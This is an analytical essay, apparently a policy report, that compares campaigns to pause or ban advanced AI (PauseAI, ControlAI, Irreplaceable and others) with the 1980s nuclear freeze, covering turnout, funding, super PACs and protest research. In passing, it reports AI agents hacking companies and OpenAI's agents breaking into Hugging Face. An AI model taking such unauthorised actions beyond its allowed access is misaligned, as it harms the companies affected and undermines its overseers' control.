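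Anyone could understand the freeze proposal without knowing the details of warheads and throw-weights. It applied to both superpowers, so opponents could not fairly call it unilateral disarmament. Satellites and seismographs could have verified compliance with much of it, although production inside factories would have been harder to monitor than tests or missile silos.

Activists in western Massachusetts tested the idea on voters first. Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, helped put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. About 59 per cent of voters approved it. Ronald Reagan won the presidency the same day on a promise to rebuild American military power. Most of the towns that voted for Reagan in those districts also voted for the freeze.

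About 300 activists met at Georgetown University in March 1981 to plan a national campaign. They decided to build local support before asking Congress for anything, and they set up a national clearinghouse with Kehler as coordinator. They chose St. Louis for it because they wanted to look like a movement from the middle of the country. The clearinghouse sent out literature and connected local groups, but it could not give them orders. Delegates at national conferences set the strategy.

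New England's town meetings suited this structure. Any local voter can speak and vote on town business at these meetings. In March 1982, about 160 Vermont towns endorsed the freeze. The votes had no legal effect on nuclear weapons, but each one gave volunteers a goal they could reach within a few weeks, produced a story in the local newspaper, and showed a member of Congress how people in the district felt. City councils and state legislatures around the country passed similar resolutions.

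Reagan administration officials helped the freeze campaign by talking about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a journalist that Americans could protect themselves by digging a hole and covering it with doors and a few feet of earth. Arms-control experts who had lost their influence in Washington began to speak at freeze events, which made the demand for a freeze look more respectable.

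### The campaign at its peak

In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, sooner than the campaign had planned. The activists gained two powerful allies and a great deal of publicity, but from then on politicians had a large say in what "freeze" meant.

On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, an estimated half a million to a million people marched through Manhattan to Central Park. The freeze campaign was only one member of the coalition behind the rally, whose organisers had quarrelled for months over whether to add demands about racism and American intervention abroad.

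Less than two months later the House of Representatives voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze resolution with one that Reagan supported, which called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their arsenals to equal levels. That autumn ten states held referendums on the freeze, and voters approved it in all but Arizona. The vote was close in California, with about 52 per cent in favour, after the administration had campaigned against the measure.

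The November elections also brought more Democrats into the House, which passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983, after weeks of amendments. One amendment would cancel the freeze if the two countries did not agree on reductions within a reasonable time. The resolution was only advice to the president about what to negotiate, and it did not stop or delay any weapons.

Later the same month the House voted to continue funding the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads, with support from many members who had just voted for the freeze. A vote for the freeze had become an easy way to express concern about nuclear war. The campaign had thousands of volunteers who could persuade a town meeting, but it had not prepared them to punish a representative for supporting the missile. That October the Senate set aside the Kennedy-Hatfield proposal by 58 votes to 40.

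### Reagan's answers and the 1984 election

Reagan at first attacked the campaign, suggesting in 1982 that foreign agents had helped instigate it. In March 1983 he asked a convention of evangelical Christians to reject the freeze, in the speech where he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire".

The Reagan administration's more effective responses to the freeze campaign addressed the same fear that drove the campaign. The administration opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe in November 1981, and in May 1982 Reagan proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. People who wanted fewer weapons could now support the president's negotiations, and officials could argue that a freeze would leave the Soviet Union ahead, with no reason to bargain.

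Two weeks after the evangelical speech, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. Many physicists doubted that it could work. It was politically clever because it offered a way to escape the threat of nuclear war without trusting the Soviet Union. Freeze supporters had to explain why a defensive system could be dangerous, which took much longer than explaining a freeze.

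In late 1983 American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks. In January 1984, at the start of an election year, Reagan softened his tone in a speech about what ordinary Russians and Americans had in common. Activists set up a separate political committee to work for sympathetic candidates, and the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the freeze, but Reagan won 49 states.

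Polls at the time generally found that more than two-thirds of Americans favoured a freeze, so millions of freeze supporters must have voted for Ronald Reagan, its best-known opponent. Political mediation theory would predict this weakness. Officials saw that they could oppose the freeze, or support a harmless version of it, and still win elections.

Donations and volunteer numbers fell after the election. The campaign moved its headquarters to Washington and tried more specific demands, such as cutting off money for nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. In 1987 it merged with SANE, the old test-ban group. SANE had a central membership list, paid lobbyists and canvassers who raised money door to door, while the freeze campaign had local groups. The two might have been more effective if they had merged in 1982, when there were crowds to recruit from.

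### Why the freeze campaign declined

The sociologist David Meyer, in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), argues that ordinary politics absorbed the campaign. Members of Congress adopted the freeze as a general expression of support for arms control and dropped the demand to stop building weapons. The activists accepted this because they wanted respectable allies, and they played down their wider criticism of nuclear strategy. Once Reagan was negotiating and had moderated his language, the experts and moderate politicians who had given the campaign authority returned to their usual work. Meyer's account fits the MX vote very well. In Gamson's terms, this was co-optation, because the campaign won acceptance without the new advantages it wanted.

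Lawrence Wittner, whose history of the test-ban movement reached a similar verdict, gives the freeze campaign more credit. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser from 1983 to 1985, told Wittner that the White House had seen the campaign as a serious threat to congressional support for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. On this view, the administration negotiated partly to calm the public, which led to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

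That treaty is hard to use as evidence. Reagan had proposed its central bargain, no intermediate-range missiles on either side, in November 1981. He did so mainly in answer to protests in Europe, before the freeze was a major force in Washington. The Soviet Union accepted the bargain only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Reagan himself also disliked nuclear weapons, and his admirers credit the military build-up with forcing Soviet concessions. Wittner can reply that Gorbachev listened to antinuclear scientists and that public pressure made it harder for Reagan's advisers to block a deal. It is still hard to show that the American freeze campaign, as distinct from the European movement or Gorbachev, was decisive.

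Meyer and Wittner are partly answering different questions. A president can absorb a movement by giving it some of what it wants, so the campaign could have shrunk for the reasons Meyer gives and still influenced policy as Wittner argues. The freeze itself reached the national agenda but never became formal policy, and neither account supports the claim that it succeeded.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* gives supporters a much simpler version of this story, in which a million people filled Central Park and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." But US-Soviet relations got worse for more than a year after the rally, and the treaty came five and a half years later. An organiser who expects one very large march to persuade a government will probably underestimate how much work has to follow it.

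### The groups campaigning against advanced AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, only a handful of people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By mid-2026, PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people applied to volunteer each month. It demands a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI.

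PauseAI's structure is almost the reverse of the freeze campaign's. Until recently, about twenty people shaped its direction, though not all of the same people came to each meeting. After a change of leadership in December 2025, they were replaced by a small paid executive team that answers to a board. National chapters run their own campaigns, but each adopts a common charter and code of conduct, and the central organisation can revoke a chapter's right to use the name. Important press enquiries go up to the communications director.

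This should make it harder for politicians or new recruits to redefine the demand, as happened with the freeze. It also gives ordinary members less say. Volunteers who disagree with the central leadership can leave more easily than they can outvote it, and an organisation that depends on unpaid work would struggle if many of them left.

The number of people who apply is a poor guide to the number who work. Miller estimated that about 20 people regularly help the British branch behind the scenes, each for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 more come to events fairly reliably. The French chapter has more than 100 paying members and employs its own staff. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, which is a serious gap for a group that wants a treaty including China.

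PauseAI US is a separate organisation, led by Holly Elmore. It wants a global treaty against smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, but it also lobbies for state and federal safeguards. It relies on volunteers to run local groups, and *Local Group Leader*, a recruitment notice, lists it as active in 20 American cities. It expects group leaders to give five to ten hours a week, which is a large commitment for a volunteer, and losing one leader can close a chapter.

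Stop AI began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024 after some activists decided that PauseAI's lawful methods were too mild. The small group wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking OpenAI's doors. Stop the AI Race also protests outside AI companies' offices. It asks their chief executives to pledge to pause if their rivals do the same, a commitment that would be easier to obtain than a law but also easier to abandon.

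ControlAI, founded in London in 2023, relies mainly on professional staff, who brief legislators, ask them to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, and campaign for a ban on superintelligence. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. ControlAI therefore has the lobbying capacity that most of the protest groups lack, and those groups could supply the constituents Bricmont asked for. Da Rui and Fournes propose roughly this division of labour.

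Two newer American groups have recruited experienced organisers from other causes. Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director on 10 August. Its announcement (Humans in Control, 2026) describes a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders who then recruit and lead their own teams. One legal arm pays for education and training. American law forbids that arm to fund work with election candidates, but a second arm can do it.

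The group is concentrating on states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, where its volunteers will attend candidates' events and ask what they would do about AI. It wants the next president to act in early 2029 and eventually secure a verifiable agreement that nobody may develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. This plan responds to the freeze campaign's electoral weakness, since primary candidates have reason to court small groups of committed voters. It also depends on superintelligence not arriving before 2029. Humans in Control considered it too early to judge whether the volunteers would stay and build teams that could run without close supervision.

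Irreplaceable started in August 2026. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes its founders as climate activists, leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions. The group wants a freeze on AI development so that Congress and the public can set rules, and its partners include Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race. Irreplaceable took the word "freeze" from Forsberg's campaign. Her call listed the activities that would stop, but "Freeze AI Now" leaves open whether the freeze applies to training larger models, releasing them or building data centres. Legislators could therefore define it themselves, as they did in 1983.

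### How many people turn up

The largest protest devoted to AI by early 2026 took place in London on 28 February. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mostly with present-day harms, led a march past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak, and reports Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including an indoor assembly. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's recollection, puts attendance in the "thousands", far above the other estimates.

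On Tuesday 20 October Irreplaceable held a national walkout with rallies in some 50 American cities and college campuses, an impressive number for a group less than three months old. Turnout was small in San Francisco, the industry's home city, where about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been around 1,200, but the other rallies may have been much larger or smaller.

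PauseAI UK marched again in London on 21 November. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reports hundreds of protesters (*Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, 2026). Mills, writing on a little-known AI news site, puts the number at around 1,000 but does not explain who counted (*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, 2026). Mills also reports that hundreds joined a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 5 December.

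Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organised the December march, which should not count as support for a pause. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people worried about copyright, surveillance, misinformation and the environment, and called for regulation and democratic oversight. Many of the marchers might also want a halt to superintelligence, but the organisers had not asked them to march for one.

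### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in early 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. The group's plans depend on fast growth. In one scenario, the protests keep doubling until an AI disaster alarms the public, and then a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations.

A sympathetic commenter objected that PauseAI and Pull the Plug had held the February march jointly and drawn roughly equal numbers, so only about 150 people had come for a pause. The commenter put turnout over two and a half years at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, which did not clearly double every seven months. An unusually small protest in February 2025 also did not fit that trend.

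The difference between the growth estimates comes mostly from the final attendance figure. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is nearly four doublings in 27 months, or one about every seven months. If the final figure is 150, there are just under three doublings, each taking more than nine months. Miller replied that the criticisms were basically valid and that nobody should treat seven months as precise, but that 150 was a bit low because many people had come for both groups. He maintained that the protests were growing at an increasing rate.

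The November march came almost nine months after the February one. If attendance had doubled every seven months, 300 people would have become about 710, and 150 would have become about 360. "Hundreds" is consistent with either number, and with almost no growth. If 1,000 people came, the protests grew faster than Miller had claimed, doubling about every five months from 300. The later counts are too vague to confirm or refute the trend.

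A sudden news event could also explain the increase better than steady doubling, and one such jump does not imply another seven months later. In September 2026 an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly warned that AI might kill everyone, soon after reports of AI agents hacking companies. Foot (2026) reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. Miller told the newspaper that growth had been steady for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed."

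The commenter also worked out what the million-person scenario would require. Doubling every seven months from 300 gives only about 10,000 marchers by early 2029, so a disaster would have to make the crowd a hundred times larger. The commenter guessed a 50 per cent chance that the trend would hold, a 10 per cent chance of a large enough disaster and a 10 per cent chance that the government would respond, and multiplied them to get 0.5 per cent. Miller objected that a government would be much more likely than that to respond after a disaster, and put the chance of the disaster at about 30 per cent. He is right to object to the multiplication, but his version makes success depend even more on a disaster.

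Miller expects the group to grow mainly because of progress in AI. Yet he blamed the poor turnout in February 2025 on having been busy, and said attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. If so, a shortage of organisers could limit the protests more than a shortage of frightened people. Even if 1,000 people marched in November, they were at most about one in twenty of those who had signed up in September, and earlier in the year the British branch had only about 20 regular helpers to follow up with new sign-ups.

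## Who pays for prohibition campaigns and what the money buys

PauseAI's British branch had too few helpers, partly because it had too little money. It costs about £100,000 a year to run, and in spring 2026 its parent organisation could promise funding only until the end of June. An appeal for donations at first raised about £5,000. The branch survived and marched again in November, but a group with only a few months' funding cannot easily offer anyone a permanent job.

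### Sources of movement money

Dues give a campaign the most independence, because no single member can threaten to withdraw much money. They also arrive every month, whatever is in the news, but they build up slowly. PauseAI's French chapter was the first in the federation to support itself, but 100 members giving €20 a month each would raise only €24,000 a year, which would hardly cover one salary.

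Small donors can give a campaign a lot of money within days of an accident or scandal, and they leave the organisers in control. Their donations tend to stop when the fear passes, as they did for the nuclear freeze campaign after 1984.

A foundation can pay several salaries for several years, but it may take months to decide and usually wants a plan with measurable results. American tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, so they tend to fund research and public education. Wealthy individuals decide much faster because they have no board to convince. They can also stop giving just as quickly, and if one person supplies half the budget, the staff will hesitate to say anything that person dislikes.

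Governments pay for campaigns that suit their foreign policy. Norway, for example, supported the campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons. This funding can be substantial, but an election can end it. A government is also unlikely to pay for a campaign against a technology it is racing to build.

### Does foundation money tame movements?

Activists have long suspected foundations of making the movements they fund more timid. The sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986), which follows the American civil rights movement from the 1950s to 1980. Foundations gave little until black protesters had forced the issue onto the national agenda. Most of the money then went to professional organisations, such as legal defence funds, and to moderate groups, a pattern Jenkins and Eckert called channelling. Foundations paid for lawyers and project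 staff, who over time made up more of the movement, so they could change it without bribing anyone to change their goals.

Herbert Haines's *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) examines the income of seven civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. Outside donations to the moderates rose steeply in the 1960s as militants and urban riots alarmed white donors. The National Urban League, one of the most cautious groups, gained a great deal, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee lost much of its outside support once it took up Black Power. Haines concluded that radicals had made donors more willing to fund moderates, which sociologists now call a positive radical flank effect.

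Both studies conclude that the money followed protest, but they differ on its effects. Jenkins and Eckert suggest that professional staff may have hastened the end of mass protest, though the staff also helped enforce the laws protesters had won. Haines stresses that moderates could do more because radicals existed. Both accounts can be true of the same movement, and both rest on a single case in which riots gave donors reason to worry.

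In AI safety, by contrast, the money came before the protests. Large donors began funding research on AI risk around 2015, eight years before PauseAI's first protest, so they can't have been reacting to demonstrations. By the time anyone wanted to organise protests, the field consisted mostly of researchers and policy analysts, and its funders were used to judging research proposals. This probably put protest groups at a disadvantage when they asked those funders for money.

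### Paying for campaigns against nuclear weapons and landmines

The nuclear freeze campaign fits the older pattern. Between 1982 and 1984, American foundations roughly tripled their grants for international security and the prevention of nuclear war, to about $50 million a year. By then the campaign had already held its largest rally. Universities and policy institutes received much of the money. The campaign's local groups kept most of what they raised, and its national clearinghouse had no dues-paying members in the early years. The clearinghouse therefore depended on grants and a few large donors when it needed lobbyists in Washington.

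The campaign to ban landmines cost little. Six organisations started it in 1992, and each member group paid for its own work. The Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation employed the coordinator, Jody Williams. When the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, it did not legally exist and had no bank account to receive the money. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the prize in 2017 for its work on a treaty banning these weapons, had a budget of about $1 million a year. Norway was an important early funder of ICAN but cut its support after a change of government.

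These budgets are a poor guide to what a ban costs. Charities that already treated mine victims supplied the landmine campaign with staff and evidence, and friendly governments paid for the conferences. Manufacturers had little money at stake, since a simple anti-personnel mine could sell for as little as $3. ICAN got its treaty without persuading any nuclear-armed country to join. A campaign that needs the United States and China to restrain some of the world's most valuable companies would probably cost far more.

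Depending on one funder is a separate danger. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which had been supplying close to half of all philanthropic money for nuclear security, announced that it would leave the field after a last round of about $30 million in grants. Outside evaluators had doubted that its programme could reach its main goal. The following year Russia invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats, but MacArthur did not return. Although its decision was reasonable for a foundation that wants measurable progress, it was very hard on the organisations that lost its funding, because the political conditions that made progress unlikely also made their work more necessary.

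### California's vote on labelling genetically modified food

In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many foods made from genetically modified crops. This was a much milder demand than a ban. In mid-September, a poll for the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times* found 61 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

Opponents spent about $46 million, and supporters about $9 million. Monsanto, the largest maker of genetically modified seeds, gave more than $8 million, nearly as much as the whole campaign for labels spent. In their television advertisements, opponents warned of higher grocery bills and frivolous lawsuits, and mocked the exemptions for restaurant meals, alcohol and meat from animals raised on modified grain. They mostly avoided the question of whether the food was safe.

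By late October the same pollsters found 44 per cent in favour and 42 per cent against. The measure lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6. If everyone who had decided by the October poll voted as they said they would, the undecided voters voted against it by about two to one.

The measure's lead shrank from 36 points to 2 in about five weeks of heavy advertising, and the $46 million very likely contributed. Money was not the only cause, since support for ballot measures often falls as voters learn the details, many newspapers opposed this one, and its exemptions were awkward to defend. Blocking a measure only requires making voters doubt it, and the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups are much better at blocking measures than at passing their own.

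Advertisements against Proposition 37 focused on its details, where supporters were weakest. The definitions in the Sanders-Casar bill would give opponents plenty of material for similar advertisements. Early polls in favour of a halt are therefore weak evidence of how people would vote after two months of advertisements about what else the law might forbid.

### What the campaigns against advanced AI live on

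PauseAI operated on less than $600,000 in total between its founding in 2023 and the summer of 2026, and in its early days almost everyone worked unpaid. An undated PauseAI roadmap lists about €90,000 in the bank and a grant of free Google advertising worth $10,000 a month. In 2025 PauseAI announced a "significant boost" from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the Statement on Superintelligence, and advertised four paid jobs.

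The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Audited Financial Statements* record $45.2 million in contributions. In an average week that year, the institute took in more than PauseAI had spent in three years.

In mid-2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. Fournes, its chief executive, then reported a donation that should add two months, and said the organisation would rely on volunteers again if funding ran out. So PauseAI was planning only months ahead when tens of thousands of people signed up in September. Fournes soon told readers that it was short of capacity and needed help.

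The American group had been through something similar in late 2024. PauseAI US (2024) told supporters that it had money only until the end of the year, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported it before, unexpectedly gave it nothing in its main round. The fund distributes money largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. More recently, the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000. Both groups have depended on the decisions of very few funders.

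With $300,000 a year, PauseAI plans to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would add regional organisers, a policy director and a full-time fundraiser. With $3.5 million, it could place lobbyists in several capitals and run its first advertising campaigns. In its earlier roadmap, PauseAI planned to spend the first €200,000 of new money on social media, video and web design, so its priorities have shifted towards the organisers it lacked in September. Even the most expensive plan would cost less than a tenth of what the Future of Life Institute received in 2025.

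Grassroots groups get a very small share of the money for AI safety. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that between 30 and 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is only $200 million, PauseAI's average of under $200,000 a year is less than 0.1 per cent of it. All the grassroots groups together would need ten times PauseAI's budget to reach 1 per cent. They may have reached that share in 2026, since several new groups have paid staff.

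Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety, and adds that organisations used to scarcity stop attempting ambitious projects even when they could take them on. Gates founded Humans in Control and so is not neutral, but the figures support this judgement. It is less certain that more money would produce a larger movement. ControlAI has about ten times PauseAI's budget, according to Fournes, and has used it to reach legislators instead of building a mass membership.

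### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Far more money went into elections. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the main super PAC opposing strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, mostly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its chief rival, Public First, supports candidates who want binding safety rules.

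*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending up to 6 November at $27.9 million by pro-industry PACs and $44.4 million by PACs on the other side. Few people had expected the industry to be outspent. It was, partly because its donors became reluctant to give. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

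The true gap may be smaller. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked the election spending for The Intercept. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Some of that money may not appear in the usual counts. Public First's nonprofit arm does not have to name its donors, and the newsletter article *The Influence Machine* traces at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors through the nonprofit to super PACs.

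The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Shortly before the Democratic primary in June, Molly White counted $6.3 million from Leading the Future's network against Bores and about $3.5 million from Public First's network in support. The Intercept later counted $21.3 million in spending on Bores by the two networks. Hashim and Irwin attribute $8.2 million of the spending to Leading the Future, which suggests that Bores's backers eventually spent more. Bores still lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that, after the November elections, Public First claimed "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

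Very little of the $44.4 million went to campaigning for a halt to superintelligence. Public First wants rules for the leading AI companies. Guardrails Alliance, another group included in the total, gets money from tech workers and teachers' unions, and Gage describes its complaint as more about who controls AI than about the technology. These groups make it safer for politicians to support AI regulation, which may later help bring about a halt. They could also settle for much less than a halt, and a campaign that cannot pay for its own election work would have little influence over that decision.

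### Safety money from AI companies

Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage, and its chief executive and researchers gave to Public First's PACs. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and executives that gave more than $180 million to political groups tied to the industry. So the same gifts can count as either safety money or industry influence, depending on the tally.

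Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic's staff may sincerely fear the technology, and the company may also prefer rules that it can already meet. Those motives would conflict over a prohibition, because it would stop Anthropic from building its most valuable future products. The company would probably not fund a campaign for one.

Philanthropy has the same problem. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the largest donor to AI safety. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, predicted in September 2026 that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how much those companies are worth. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company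 that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. One person Chen consulted cited an AI model's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of such a crash, and thought it was, if anything, too low. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because the money would be less useful if AI had stalled. That may reassure researchers, but a campaign for a halt could cause the crash itself if it looked likely to succeed, and so lose its funding just before the decisive vote.

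There is little direct evidence that donors who own shares in AI companies have softened anyone's conclusions. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, another newsletter article, criticises SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, because its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. But the article also mentions three downgrades, so the ratings have not all been favourable. Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, which was against his interest as an Anthropic investor. Any bias is more likely to affect which groups get money than what those groups say. Publishing a list of donors and their holdings would at least let outsiders check.

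### The charge that donors manufactured the movement

In November 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, argued that wealthy donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their money to a few donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and the total exceeds $1 billion.

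The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, puts the total far higher, at $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion pledged, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. These figures probably include a lot of giving unrelated to AI, since Coefficient Giving also spends heavily on global health and farm animal welfare.

The charge is a hostile version of an idea that McCarthy and Zald took seriously, that organisers with money can create or shape a grievance as well as respond to one. It has some merit, because a few donors paid for much of the early work on extinction risk when hardly anyone else was worried, and they still help to publicise that risk. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* summarises a Washington Post investigation into how ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation work with social media influencers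 to warn people about superintelligence.

Donor funding is a much weaker explanation of public distrust in general. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combines two issues, and people who are angry about a data centre's electricity use knew about their bills without hearing from effective altruists. Donors also gave oddly little to the groups that organise mass movements if they were trying to manufacture one. PauseAI's sign-ups surged in September 2026 after alarming news, when the organisation was nearly out of money.

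## How far protest and public opinion move policy

A surge of sign-ups like PauseAI's is useful only if having more supporters changes what governments do. Social scientists have tried to measure this effect for decades, and their estimates range from almost none to fairly large.

Protest's effect on policy is hard to measure because the two often share causes. An accident can bring people onto the streets and also persuade a minister to act, and the minister might have acted without the protests. A review of Marco Giugni's book *Social Protest and Policy Change* gives the movement against the Vietnam War as an example. The reviewer considers it virtually impossible to trace clear effects of the size of the protests on war spending or casualties.

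### Protest, opinion and allies together

Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, followed the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements from 1977 to 1995. Giugni's research on these movements counts the protests that a major newspaper reported, in the American case *The New York Times*, and compares them with measures of policy such as spending on defence and the environment. It tests three accounts of how protest might work:

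- direct: protest changes policy by itself
- mediated: protest first shifts public opinion or wins allies in government, and they change policy
- joint: protest changes policy only when opinion and allies are already favourable

*Social movements and policy change*, a working paper by Giugni and Passy covering 1975 to 1995, found little support for the direct account, since movements had little or no effect by themselves. It found no support for the mediated account either, in which protest first shifts public opinion or wins allies, and these then change policy. The joint account, in which protest works in combination with public support and allies, fitted best. These factors multiply, so if public support or the number of allies is close to zero, doubling the size of the protests achieves almost nothing.

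The sociologist Jon Agnone's study of 406 pro-environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994 was more encouraging. He found that demonstrations did more to get such bills passed than work inside the system did, according to the University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004). Democratic majorities in Congress also helped.

Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) explain that in Agnone's theory, public opinion drives legislation and protest amplifies its effect, while in Giugni's, a movement needs public opinion on its side to have any effect. The practical advice is nearly the same, because under either theory protest for an unpopular demand achieves little. Bernardi and colleagues add that researchers had tested these ideas in only a few countries or on a few issues.

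Part of the disagreement may come from what each researcher studied. Agnone counted laws, including minor ones, on a subject that was popular for much of the period. Giugni looked at three movements, two of which challenged energy or defence policy. The summary of *Social Protest and Policy Change* limits the combined effect to issues that do not threaten power holders too seriously. Superintelligence is probably not one of those issues.

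Neither study provides much evidence about bans. The budget study covers nineteen years, which gives few observations because governments set most budgets once a year. A ban may also hardly show up in a budget, so a movement could fail to change spending for two decades and then win a prohibition in a single vote. The bills in Agnone's study mostly regulated industries and protected land.

### Rain on the Tea Party

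*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by the economists Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, gets around the problem of shared causes by using rainfall. It studies the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics, so the paper compares counties where it rained that day with counties that were equally likely to have rain but stayed dry.

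Counties where it didn't rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had larger rallies, and the effects lasted. Local Tea Party groups in those counties grew stronger, residents moved towards the movement's views, and more people voted Republican in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester produced between 7 and 14 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from places with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

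This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a time series can provide. One statistical weakness is that weather covers whole regions, so neighbouring counties are not really separate tests. The larger problem for a prohibition movement is that Tea Party supporters had a major party to vote for, while PauseAI marchers often have no such candidate because both parties are divided over AI.

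The rain also affected only the size of the crowds, not their demands. The study supports spending money on turnout, especially at a movement's first national event, but it cannot show that larger crowds would get a legislature to shut down an industry.

### The 3.5 per cent figure

Activists often claim that a movement wins once 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who assembled data with Maria Stephan on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them tried to remove a government, expel an occupying power or secede. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak.

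In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth called the 3.5% participation threshold a rule of thumb and reported two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–2014. Few campaigns reach that threshold, so the rule depends on a small number of cases, and most successful campaigns succeeded without reaching it. The causation may also run partly the other way, since people are more willing to join a revolt when the regime already looks weak.

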